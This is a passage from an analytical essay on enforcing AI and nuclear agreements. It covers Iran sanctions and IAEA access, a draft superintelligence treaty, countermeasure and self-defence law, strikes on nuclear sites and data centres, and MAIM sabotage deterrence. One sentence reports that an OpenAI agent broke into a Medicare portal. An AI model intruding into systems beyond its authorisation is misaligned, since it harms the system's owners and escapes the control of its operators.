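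The argument about the date is weaker, because the resolution also provided that its expiry clause would lapse if the old sanctions returned. If the snapback was valid, it took effect three weeks before the deadline and cancelled the expiry. The dispute therefore depends on whether the Europeans still had the right to trigger it. The text favors them, since they never left the deal and the resolution requires only notice from a participant. But the Russian objection rests on a respectable legal principle, that a party that has broken a bargain should not be able to claim its benefits, and Iran was keeping to the limits when the United States withdrew. The Council could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, but it has not.

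### Sanctions without anyone to run them

By late 2026, the West held that the UN sanctions on Iran bound every UN member, while Russia, China and Iran held that they bound none. The Security Council committee that oversees the sanctions, called the 1737 Committee after the 2006 resolution that created it, could do no work because it had no chair, which Council members must choose by consensus. On 10 September, Russia and China resisted an attempt to revive the committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

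A week later Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution that would have extended the mandate of a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions on Iran. The vote was 11 to 2 with two abstentions, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reported. The two countries had already rejected eight candidates for the panel in April. Britain's ambassador said the veto did not affect the sanctions themselves, and compared it with the one Russia cast in March 2024 to end 14 years of expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea.

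In March the Council had voted by the same numbers on whether to hold its debate on Iran, and the debate went ahead because the Charter does not allow vetoes on procedural questions. Snapback had reversed the effect of the veto for one decision, the return of the sanctions, but the monitors still needed an ordinary resolution and the committee still needed an agreed chair. The WTO system broke down over a similar need for agreement, because its rulings took effect automatically but members still had to agree on the judges.

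A drafter who wanted a snapback to work over a great power's objections would also need to make the appointment of monitors automatic. The drafter could name the chair and experts in the clause, or keep the existing ones in place until the Council agrees on replacements.

The snapback still had some effect. The EU and Britain restored their own sanctions, and banks and shipping companies in many other countries will avoid business that might be illegal. But the governments that reject the sanctions include those most able to sell Iran weapons or buy its oil. Locetta, the American representative, said the experts would have exposed banned defence cooperation between Iran and its partners, which may be one reason Russia did not want them.

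The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 15 months after finding it in breach. Under the agency's statute, the board "shall report" non-compliance, but the board treats the timing as its own choice and passes a second resolution to make the report. The vote to report Iran was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described Council action as unlikely. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

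After the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then passed a series of sanctions resolutions, which Russia and China voted for. The rules were the same 20 years later, so the Council's different response came from changed relations among the great powers. Russia, for example, now buys drones designed in Iran for its war in Ukraine.

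The inspectors know less than they did before the finding. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, reported in November 2026 that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The agency did not know the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. By the agency's own measure, that would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

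Iran says it will accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, and that it does not have to submit to full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. The Business Times points out that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, though this does not show that the findings caused the attacks. A government that expects to be attacked after a finding will work harder to keep inspectors from gathering the evidence for one, which lowers q as well.

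### Five days to explain a data centre

The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues has a much faster dispute procedure. Any member can raise a concern about another. The accused state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the American-Chinese Executive Council and ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or make the state give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", the draft's term for measures that include sabotage and military strikes.

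The procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues cut this to five days because AI moves quickly, and say that even five may be too long. They want rulings to come soon enough that states will wait for them before acting on their own.

Whether five days is fast enough depends on the size of the project. A site with 1,000 H100 chips would need about 23 days to reach the draft's limit on training, which would leave time to stop it. A site with 10,000 chips would reach the limit in two days, and a site with 100,000 in six hours, both before their governments had to explain anything.

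This is less alarming than it sounds, because sites of that size are hard to hide and would normally already have inspectors. A member with good evidence could also skip the exchange of letters and ask for an inspection. The limit is low enough that a run exceeding it would not usually be a disaster by itself.

The procedure slows after the five days because the draft sets deadlines for the accused state but none for the Executive Council. The draft also gives no separate voting rule for finding a violation, so the consensus rule that lets either superpower block an inspection would apparently let it block a ruling against itself. In the model, r would then be zero for the two countries with the most to gain from cheating, even if they had to explain themselves sooner. The procedure could work well against any other country if the United States and China wanted the same outcome.

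Negotiators could borrow the WTO's rule instead. The draft's Technical Body would rule on a suspected violation, and its ruling would stand unless both the United States and China rejected it. An accused superpower could then no longer block the finding alone. It could still ignore the penalty, but other states could act on an official verdict rather than an accusation from its main rival. Both governments may find that hard to accept, since the draft now lets each veto any decision of the Technical Body.

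### Do penalties make treaties work?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states mostly keep their treaties and rarely break them deliberately. Often the text is unclear, the government lacks the money or staff to carry it out, or the change takes longer than expected. Sanctions are expensive and governments seldom use them, so Chayes and Chayes favored reporting, technical help and discussion over penalties.

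George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but thought it was weak evidence about enforcement, because states may easily keep a treaty that requires little more than they would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise do. A state usually gains more by cheating on a deeper agreement while others comply, so deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In the deterrence formula, G rises with depth, so qr or P must rise too.

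The ozone treaty gave some support to each side. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It was short of money and had said so openly, which fits the Chayes account. The other parties arranged funds to close its factories but also restricted its exports of the chemicals, and production ended in 2000. Because the help and the restriction came together, it is unclear from this case which one led Russia to end production.

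The Chayes view seems right about many of the failures that will occur in an ordinary AI reporting system, where officials misread a definition or miss a deadline. It is much less persuasive for a ban on superintelligence, which would require the two leading countries to give up something they both badly want.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of whether treaties work, gathered 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and pooled the results of the 82 with good enough data in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their makers intended, but those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed capable of improving those other treaties. *Most Existing International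 Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) therefore advises policymakers to consider using them.

This is evidence for Downs and colleagues, but the pooled studies covered only 53 treaties, Hoffman told the magazine Nautilus. More than 250,000 exist, and scholars do not choose the ones they study at random. Governments also choose which treaties to enforce, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. Enforced treaties would then look successful even if the penalties did nothing. Hoffman and colleagues also found that treaties with an effect seemed to work more through socialisation and changing norms than through long legal processes, which is closer to the Chayeses' view.

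The success of trade treaties may not carry over to weapons either. An exporter notices a new tariff at once, and its government can respond with a tariff of its own, which does limited damage and is easy to reverse. A state that learns of a secret bomb programme has no response that is as limited or as easy to reverse.

Researchers have argued about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in much the same way. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives the optimists' case. More than 190 countries have joined since 1970, only North Korea has left, and no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. The last claim is open to some doubt, because American intelligence suspected in the 1990s that North Korea already had enough plutonium for a bomb or two.

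A low rate of bomb-building among members does not prove that the treaty lowered it, because the countries that want the bomb may not have joined. If ten countries out of 100 want the bomb and all ten refuse to join, they will be the only ones that try to build it, even if the treaty has no effect. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The method is clearly better than comparing the raw rates, but a country that tends to join treaties may have separate reasons for wanting a bomb, such as a hostile neighbour.

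Earlier studies disagreed about whether NPT membership is statistically linked to less proliferation. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 such studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or nothing significant. Nearly every country has now joined the treaty, which leaves very few non-members for comparison.

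Researchers can learn little about how many other members the treaty held back by studying those that did work on a bomb, such as Iraq and Libya. Countries like Sweden are more useful cases. Sweden explored building nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s and gave up the idea around the time it signed the treaty. It may have given up partly because of the treaty, or it may have signed because it had already lost interest, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

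## Countermeasures, sabotage and military strikes

A state that has good evidence of a breach, but no hope that the Security Council will act, can still respond alone. Enforcement by one state on its own judgement is called self-help. It ranges from recalling an ambassador to bombing a reactor, and the law is less settled for the more violent responses.

The mildest responses, such as stopping voluntary aid or imposing an embargo that breaks no treaty, need no legal excuse, so a state can use them without proving that anyone wronged it. A countermeasure is an act that would be unlawful if the other state had not broken the law first, so it requires an excuse.

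### How a countermeasure works

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility, which appear in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Courts treat many of the articles as stating rules that already bind every state, although the articles are not a treaty.

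Suppose states A and B have agreed to admit each other's inspectors to their largest data centres, and a separate treaty obliges A to sell AI chips to B. B then turns A's inspectors away. A could lawfully stop selling chips if it took these steps, the second and third of which come from the text in Lexmea's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001):

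1. A establishes that B has broken a duty it owed to A.
2. A calls on B to comply.
3. A tells B that it has decided to stop the sales, and offers to negotiate. It can act before doing so if it urgently needs to preserve its rights.
4. A stops the sales to B alone, on a scale that fits the injury and, as far as possible, in a way that it can undo.
5. A resumes the sales once B has readmitted the inspectors and made good any damage. If they disagree only about the damage, A must suspend its countermeasure once the dispute is before a court that can bind them both.

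A may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or detain B's diplomats. It must also keep following any procedure the two states have agreed on for settling the dispute.

The first step is the riskiest because A judges the breach for itself. According to the Commission's commentary, reproduced in ILSA's *Countermeasures*, a state does this at its own risk. If B had a lawful reason to close the site that day, A has broken a treaty, even if its mistake was honest.

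Proportionality is only a rough test. In the 1970s France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to smaller aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast to Paris. In response, the United States ordered a halt to all Air France flights to Los Angeles. A tribunal accepted this in 1978, though it would have cost the French more, because it weighed the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses. In 1992, after Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own side. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate.

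A countermeasure must also aim to make the other state comply. Mexico taxed soft drinks made with corn syrup and defended the tax as a response to American breaches of the North American trade agreement. American companies sued, and according to ILSA, one tribunal found in 2007 that Mexico had not designed the tax to make the United States comply. A second held in 2008 that the companies had rights of their own under the agreement, which a countermeasure against their government could not remove. A state that wanted to punish a rival's AI policy by seizing one of its companies' data centres could face the same objection.

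It is unclear whether states that a breach has not injured may take countermeasures on behalf of one that it has. In 2001 the International Law Commission called this practice "embryonic" and left the question open. The practice has grown since. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's assets after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and many lawyers justify the freeze as a countermeasure on Ukraine's behalf. The question matters for a treaty on AI because a small country injured by a breach may have nothing to withhold that would put pressure on a large one.

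### When a state may use force first

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Any force it uses must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Security Council at once. Lawyers disagree about how early the right begins.

On the strictest reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence only once an attack has started. This reading follows the Charter's wording and gives governments the least room to attack out of fear. Its critics say that no government will wait for a missile to be launched, and that Article 51 calls the right "inherent", which suggests that an older right survived the Charter. They usually trace that right to the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States to destroy a steamboat supplying Canadian rebels. US Secretary of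 State Daniel Webster replied that the need for such an act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many governments now accept self-defence against an attack that is imminent in roughly this sense.

Some go further and defend prevention, which means striking a danger that may be years away. President George W. Bush's 2002 national security strategy argued for this against hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction. The argument has some force for nuclear weapons, because it may be too late to stop an attack once it is imminent. But a right to prevention would belong to every state. If A may bomb B because B could be dangerous in five years, B has a good reason to bomb A today. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, because the government that strikes will often be the one with the most alarming, and possibly the most mistaken,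 intelligence.

Britain and the United States have taken a position in between, considering how soon an attack is likely, how grave it would be and whether there will be another chance to prevent it. This "last chance" version of imminence can be applied very broadly, since a government can nearly always say that the target is about to move its equipment underground. A UN panel proposed in 2004 that states facing a more distant threat should take their evidence to the Security Council. Under that proposal, a state could not lawfully use force against such a threat if the Council refused or a permanent member cast a veto.

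A state might plead necessity instead. Under the Commission's articles, necessity can excuse an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from "grave and imminent peril", provided that the act does not seriously impair another state's essential interests. But it cannot excuse breaking a peremptory norm, a rule that allows no exceptions, and most lawyers consider the ban on aggression such a norm. Necessity might therefore excuse a limited computer intrusion, but probably not an air raid.

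### Where cyber sabotage fits

Few treaties deal specifically with one state's sabotage of another's computers, so lawyers compare its effects with those of older weapons.

| Operation | Probable status | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a rival's AI model | Espionage, which no general rule bans | Whether entering the network violates sovereignty |
| Corrupting data so that a training run fails | Unlawful interference, unless it qualifies as a countermeasure | Whether a large financial loss without physical damage can count as force |
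| Making machines destroy themselves | A use of force | Whether it is grave enough to be an armed attack |
| Causing many deaths | An armed attack | Mainly who did it |

How a state may respond to force depends on whether that force amounts to an armed attack. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. A state that suffers a lesser use of force may complain or take countermeasures, but it may not respond with force. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force.

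Governments also disagree about milder operations. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, while France said in 2019 that merely penetrating its systems could violate its sovereignty. Britain also denies that a state must always give notice of a cyber countermeasure, since the target could use the warning to fix the vulnerability. That concern is sensible, but skipping notice removes one of the few steps that might reveal a mistake before the damage is done.

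The victim has to connect the operation to a state before responding. Under the Commission's articles, a private group's conduct counts as a state's if the state instructs, directs or controls it. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, nothing suggested that the US government had directed it. Australia therefore had no obvious right to take countermeasures against the United States, unless it could show that the US government had breached a duty of its own to prevent the intrusion.

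### The record against nuclear programmes

| Attack | Legal claim | Reaction | Estimated delay | Inspectors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Self-defence against a future bomb | Unanimous condemnation, no sanctions | Disputed | Kept visiting, but missed a secret programme |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | None at the time | Very little protest | Syria is not known to have rebuilt | One visit in 2008, then years of refusals |
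| Stuxnet, Iran, around 2009 | None, as nobody admitted it | No Security Council action | Almost none to about two years | No lasting loss of access |
| Iran, June 2025 | Self-defence, and defence of Israel | The Council took no position | A few months to two years | Shut out of the bombed sites |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Several, including preventing a bomb | The Council condemned Iran's retaliation | No reliable public figure | Only one power plant |

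In Resolution 487, the Security Council called Israel's raid on Osirak a clear violation of the Charter, said Iraq was entitled to redress and asked Israel to open its nuclear sites to the IAEA. The United States voted for the resolution after making sure it contained no sanctions. Israel did not compensate Iraq or admit inspectors.

The raid may also have backfired. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used Iraqi evidence that became available after the 2003 invasion and concluded that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, while forcing it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, she found that Iraq's earlier nuclear work had been drifting, with little steady political support for a weapon. A decade after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to build one.

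The American political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps were less pessimistic about such attacks. They examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, though only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer counts only three targeted attacks: on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, on Osirak, and on the Syrian site in 2007. She treats the bombing of nuclear sites during the Iran-Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War separately. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann also surveys cases in which governments considered an attack but held back, and notes that actual attacks are relatively rare.

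The two sides partly measure different things. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of pursuing the bomb and would need six years to build one. A strike adds two years of work but angers the government, raising the chance to 60%. The strike looks like a success after seven years, when it has cut the risk of a bomb from 20% to zero, but a failure after ten, when it has tripled the risk to 60%. The Gulf War interrupted Iraq's programme in 1991, so nobody can know how the longer period would have ended there.

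Braut-Hegghammer expects the effect of an attack to depend on how advanced the programme is. A country with one imported reactor may find it too expensive to start again, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild from its engineers' knowledge and then has a stronger reason to want a deterrent. Fuhrmann and Kreps similarly concluded that strikes have delayed programmes most when the attacker moved long before the threat was imminent, which is also when strikes are hardest to justify in law.

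On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that American officials later identified as a reactor built with North Korean help. Israel said nothing officially about the raid for more than ten years, so it offered no legal justification. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site. IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium there in 2008, but Syria refused further visits, and in 2011 the agency could say only that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The mutual silence probably helped to avoid a war, but it left other states without the evidence and without a precedent they had openly accepted or condemned.

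Stuxnet was a computer worm that made centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Researchers identified it in 2010, and most attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around then. Some American officials claimed the worm set Iran back a year or two, but Iran's production of enriched uranium kept rising, and some doubt that the worm made much difference. The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to the law of cyber conflict, describes Stuxnet as a use of force but reports that its experts split over whether it was an armed attack. Iran did not claim a right to strike back, and inspectors stayed at Natanz throughout.

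### From the June 2025 strikes to the 2026 war

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft and submarines struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later. Israel argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which had fired missiles at it in 2024, and that it was running out of time to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel.

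The public evidence of an imminent threat was weak. Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, a level with no convincing civilian use for Iran and at which most of the work of reaching weapons grade is already done, but having this material did not show that it was about to attack. The IAEA's Rafael Grossi said that October that Iran was not developing nuclear weapons, according to Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons* (2025). A leaked American intelligence report estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while other American officials said about two years.

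On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel started a much larger war with hundreds of air strikes. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and American and Israeli forces hit nuclear facilities again, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* recounts. American officials gave several reasons, including the nuclear programme and a change of regime. Only the first resembles a claim of self-defence, and it was hard to reconcile with President Trump's earlier statement that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A ceasefire that began in April collapsed in July, and the war was still unsettled by late November.

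Iran told the Security Council that both rounds of attacks on its safeguarded sites were unlawful, according to a United Nations transcript. The UN secretary-general and many governments condemned the February strikes. The Council, where the United States has a veto, passed a resolution condemning Iran's retaliation against the Gulf states. Iran's ambassador later called such treatment a double standard "in which the aggressor is shielded with impunity", as Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported. In 1981, by contrast, the Council condemned the attacker, though it took no further action.

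### What inspectors can see now

Inspectors had lost track of parts of Iran's programme before the bombing. According to the United Nations record, a UN official told the Council in June 2025 that the IAEA had been unable to verify the total stock of enriched uranium since February 2021. But the agency still had inspectors in the country and could estimate the stock. It put the total at about 9,875 kg on the day the attacks began, most of it at low enrichment, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*.

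The bombing also stopped an inspection of a new enrichment plant that Iran had just declared at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. The visit never took place, and Iran has refused every request since, as Grossi told the Council in October 2026 (reported in Arab News, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). In mid-November the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or condition, according to a Reuters report relayed by Weiss (2026) in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*.

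Inspectors regained some access after the first war, but not to the three plants that the United States had bombed, according to Massoud (2025), in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*. Iran accused the agency of helping its attackers, which Grossi rejected. The second war reversed most of this recovery. DiCarlo (2026), in *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*, told the Council in July that the agency had reported no field inspections under its safeguards agreement with Iran. In the autumn, inspectors could work at the Bushehr power plant but not at Iran's other facilities, bombed or not, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

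Remote monitoring has shown no sign that Iran is repairing the bombed plants. This is evidence of some delay, but it does not rule out a small workshop in a tunnel, and the uranium enriched to 60% is still unaccounted for. In its report of 13 November, the IAEA proposed "incremental steps" towards renewed inspections, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

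Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that month that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Grossi replies that a state cannot suspend its legal obligations unilaterally. He is right about the law, but Iran has reason to fear that inspectors' reports would guide another attack. In October, Trump was still asking, "Do I make a deal, or do I finish them off?" Yet any settlement will need those reports. Grossi warned in April 2026 that without inspectors the parties would have only "an illusion of an agreement" (Euronews, 2026).

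### Drones over data centres

On 1 March 2026, as part of Iran's retaliation, drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a third centre, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. Amazon confirmed this, as Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that rent out computing on the largest scale.

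Amazon divides its cloud in the Emirates into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Iranian drone strikes took two of them offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that about 60 of Amazon's services in the region were disrupted. The attack affected businesses including banking and payments, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

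Iran also published a list of other technology targets, including sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. It argued that these were legitimate targets because they were "functional extensions of adversarial power", according to an opinion article, Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026). The laws of war are narrower, allowing an attack on a civilian building only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The US military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not said whether the attacks affected its work, as *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes. No one has publicly shown that these three buildings did military work.

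The attacks prove that a state can find large computing sites and disable them with fairly cheap weapons. They are weaker evidence of how long such an attack would delay an AI project. A bank loses business within minutes of an outage, but a developer training a model regularly saves its progress and can resume later. If drones cut the power on day 60 of a 90-day training run, the last saved copy is a day old, and repairs take 30 days, the developer finishes 31 days late. An attacker who wants a longer delay has to destroy the chips, or equipment such as transformers and cooling systems, which Dawn says can take months to replace. The developer might also move the work to another site.

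The Gulf sites were also unusually exposed because they were in states without nuclear weapons and within easy reach of a country already at war. Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons when other countries attacked their nuclear programmes. Most of the largest AI projects, however, are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, and no government has yet bombed a major technology programme in a nuclear-armed state.

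## Threatening or licensing sabotage of AI projects

Some strategists nevertheless expect the United States and China to sabotage each other's AI projects if either comes close to building superintelligence. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, named this prospect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. MIRI's draft treaty would also permit sabotage, and even military strikes, but under written conditions.

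### How MAIM would work

The only state with superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no American promise of restraint would reassure a country such as Russia. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the people who proposed MAIM, imagines the United States as the frightened party. If Beijing were about to develop superintelligence first, the article says, Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres.

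A state following this strategy would take four steps:

1. It detects the project, using spies, satellites and hackers.
2. It warns the rival what it will not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next.
3. If the rival goes ahead, it sabotages the project, at first with something limited such as a covert computer intrusion.
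4. If the rival still does not stop, it escalates, in the last resort to missile strikes on data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that these incentives already exist, because the biggest AI projects are valuable, visible and easy to damage. In its simplest form, MAIM therefore needs no treaty. They also want governments to make it safer by discussing their red lines and keeping data centres unfortified and away from cities. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post presenting their paper, suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency. For example, an AI might inspect a rival's code and report only whether the rival had complied.

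The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate. Under MAIM, the sabotage comes before the rival's project succeeds, so Hendrycks and Khoja compare the strategy to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

### Where the line is

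In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states will behave this way. They question whether superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, since China was only about six months behind, could probably steal an American model, and could keep its nuclear forces safe from hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a short lead into a huge one. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

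Wildeford and Delaney also object that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. Suppose an American company lets its models do 10% of its research this year, 20% next year, and so on. China would have to decide which step justified an attack, and the company could always take one more. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a very large number of AIs designing their successors without human help would be a usable line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. No one has taken down the American power grid, even though the generals have not said how destructive an attack would have to be.

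*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, gives a similar example. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but it would probably send more drones if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

These examples only partly fit AI. Russia can keep its drones within its own borders, and no country needs to attack the American grid. But a company that wanted to stay well within a vague limit on automated research would have to give up work that its competitors do every day.

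David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, objects that a recursion might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months to years by most projections. If those projections are wrong, Hendrycks and Khoja would want states to draw the line earlier, which would leave more time to respond but forbid more ordinary research.

### When most alarms are false

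American and British aircraft detected a secret Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. A breakthrough in AI leaves no such trace. Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms and training methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less than its American rivals, and senior officials in Washington said they were surprised.

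Arnold lists other difficulties. A breakthrough may come too quickly for anyone to notice in time. At least a dozen American laboratories build frontier models, some at several sites. Governments may also spread false information to make their projects look less advanced. An agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too, so spying could itself provoke a crisis.

Even quite good monitoring would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 5% of AI projects cross the line, and monitoring flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, the results would be:

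| | Crosses the line | Stays within it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, are true. The monitors judge nine in ten projects correctly, but harmless projects are so common that the misjudged ones set off more alarms than the dangerous ones do. A government that struck on every warning would attack 95 harmless projects and miss five dangerous ones.

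If a share b of projects cross the line, and monitors flag a share t of those and f of the rest, the proportion of true alarms is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

With the same monitors, the chance that an alarm is correct is 8% if one project in a hundred crosses the line and 69% if one in five does. Alarms are therefore least reliable when most developers comply.

False alarms also give developers less reason to obey, because a developer that expects an attack either way gains little by avoiding the forbidden research. If monitors reassess every project each quarter, with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each time, a project that never crosses the line has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9^8) of at least one false alarm within two years.

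The government's strikes would be much more accurate if it waited for a second source to confirm the first. If the two sources were independent and equally accurate, 81% of strikes would hit a dangerous project. But the government would then miss 19% of dangerous projects instead of 10%, and the second source would help much less if both relied on the same defector.

A frightened government may not wait for a second source. If a strike would certainly stop the project, acting on a warning with a 32% chance of being right makes sense to anyone who thinks a dangerous project's success would be more than about three times as bad as the consequences of the strike. A leader who expects permanent domination by an enemy will easily think so.

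Arnold fears that each side might attack early because it expects the other to do the same. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article gives a good reason to doubt this. Wrecking a rival's AI project does not generally stop the rival from wrecking one's own, so a state gains less by striking first than it might in a nuclear conflict, where a first strike can destroy the other side's weapons.

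Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility makes war more likely in a race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that the transparency they propose would reduce the danger. Their reply is fair, but a government that has announced a policy of sabotage and trained people to carry it out will probably act more readily on a false alarm than one that has not.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

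A Chinese threat to attack American data centres may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Sabotage might also fail, since a developer can rebuild or move its training to another site. According to Delaney, China has a history of issuing "final warnings" that it did little to follow through on, so Washington might assume China was bluffing.

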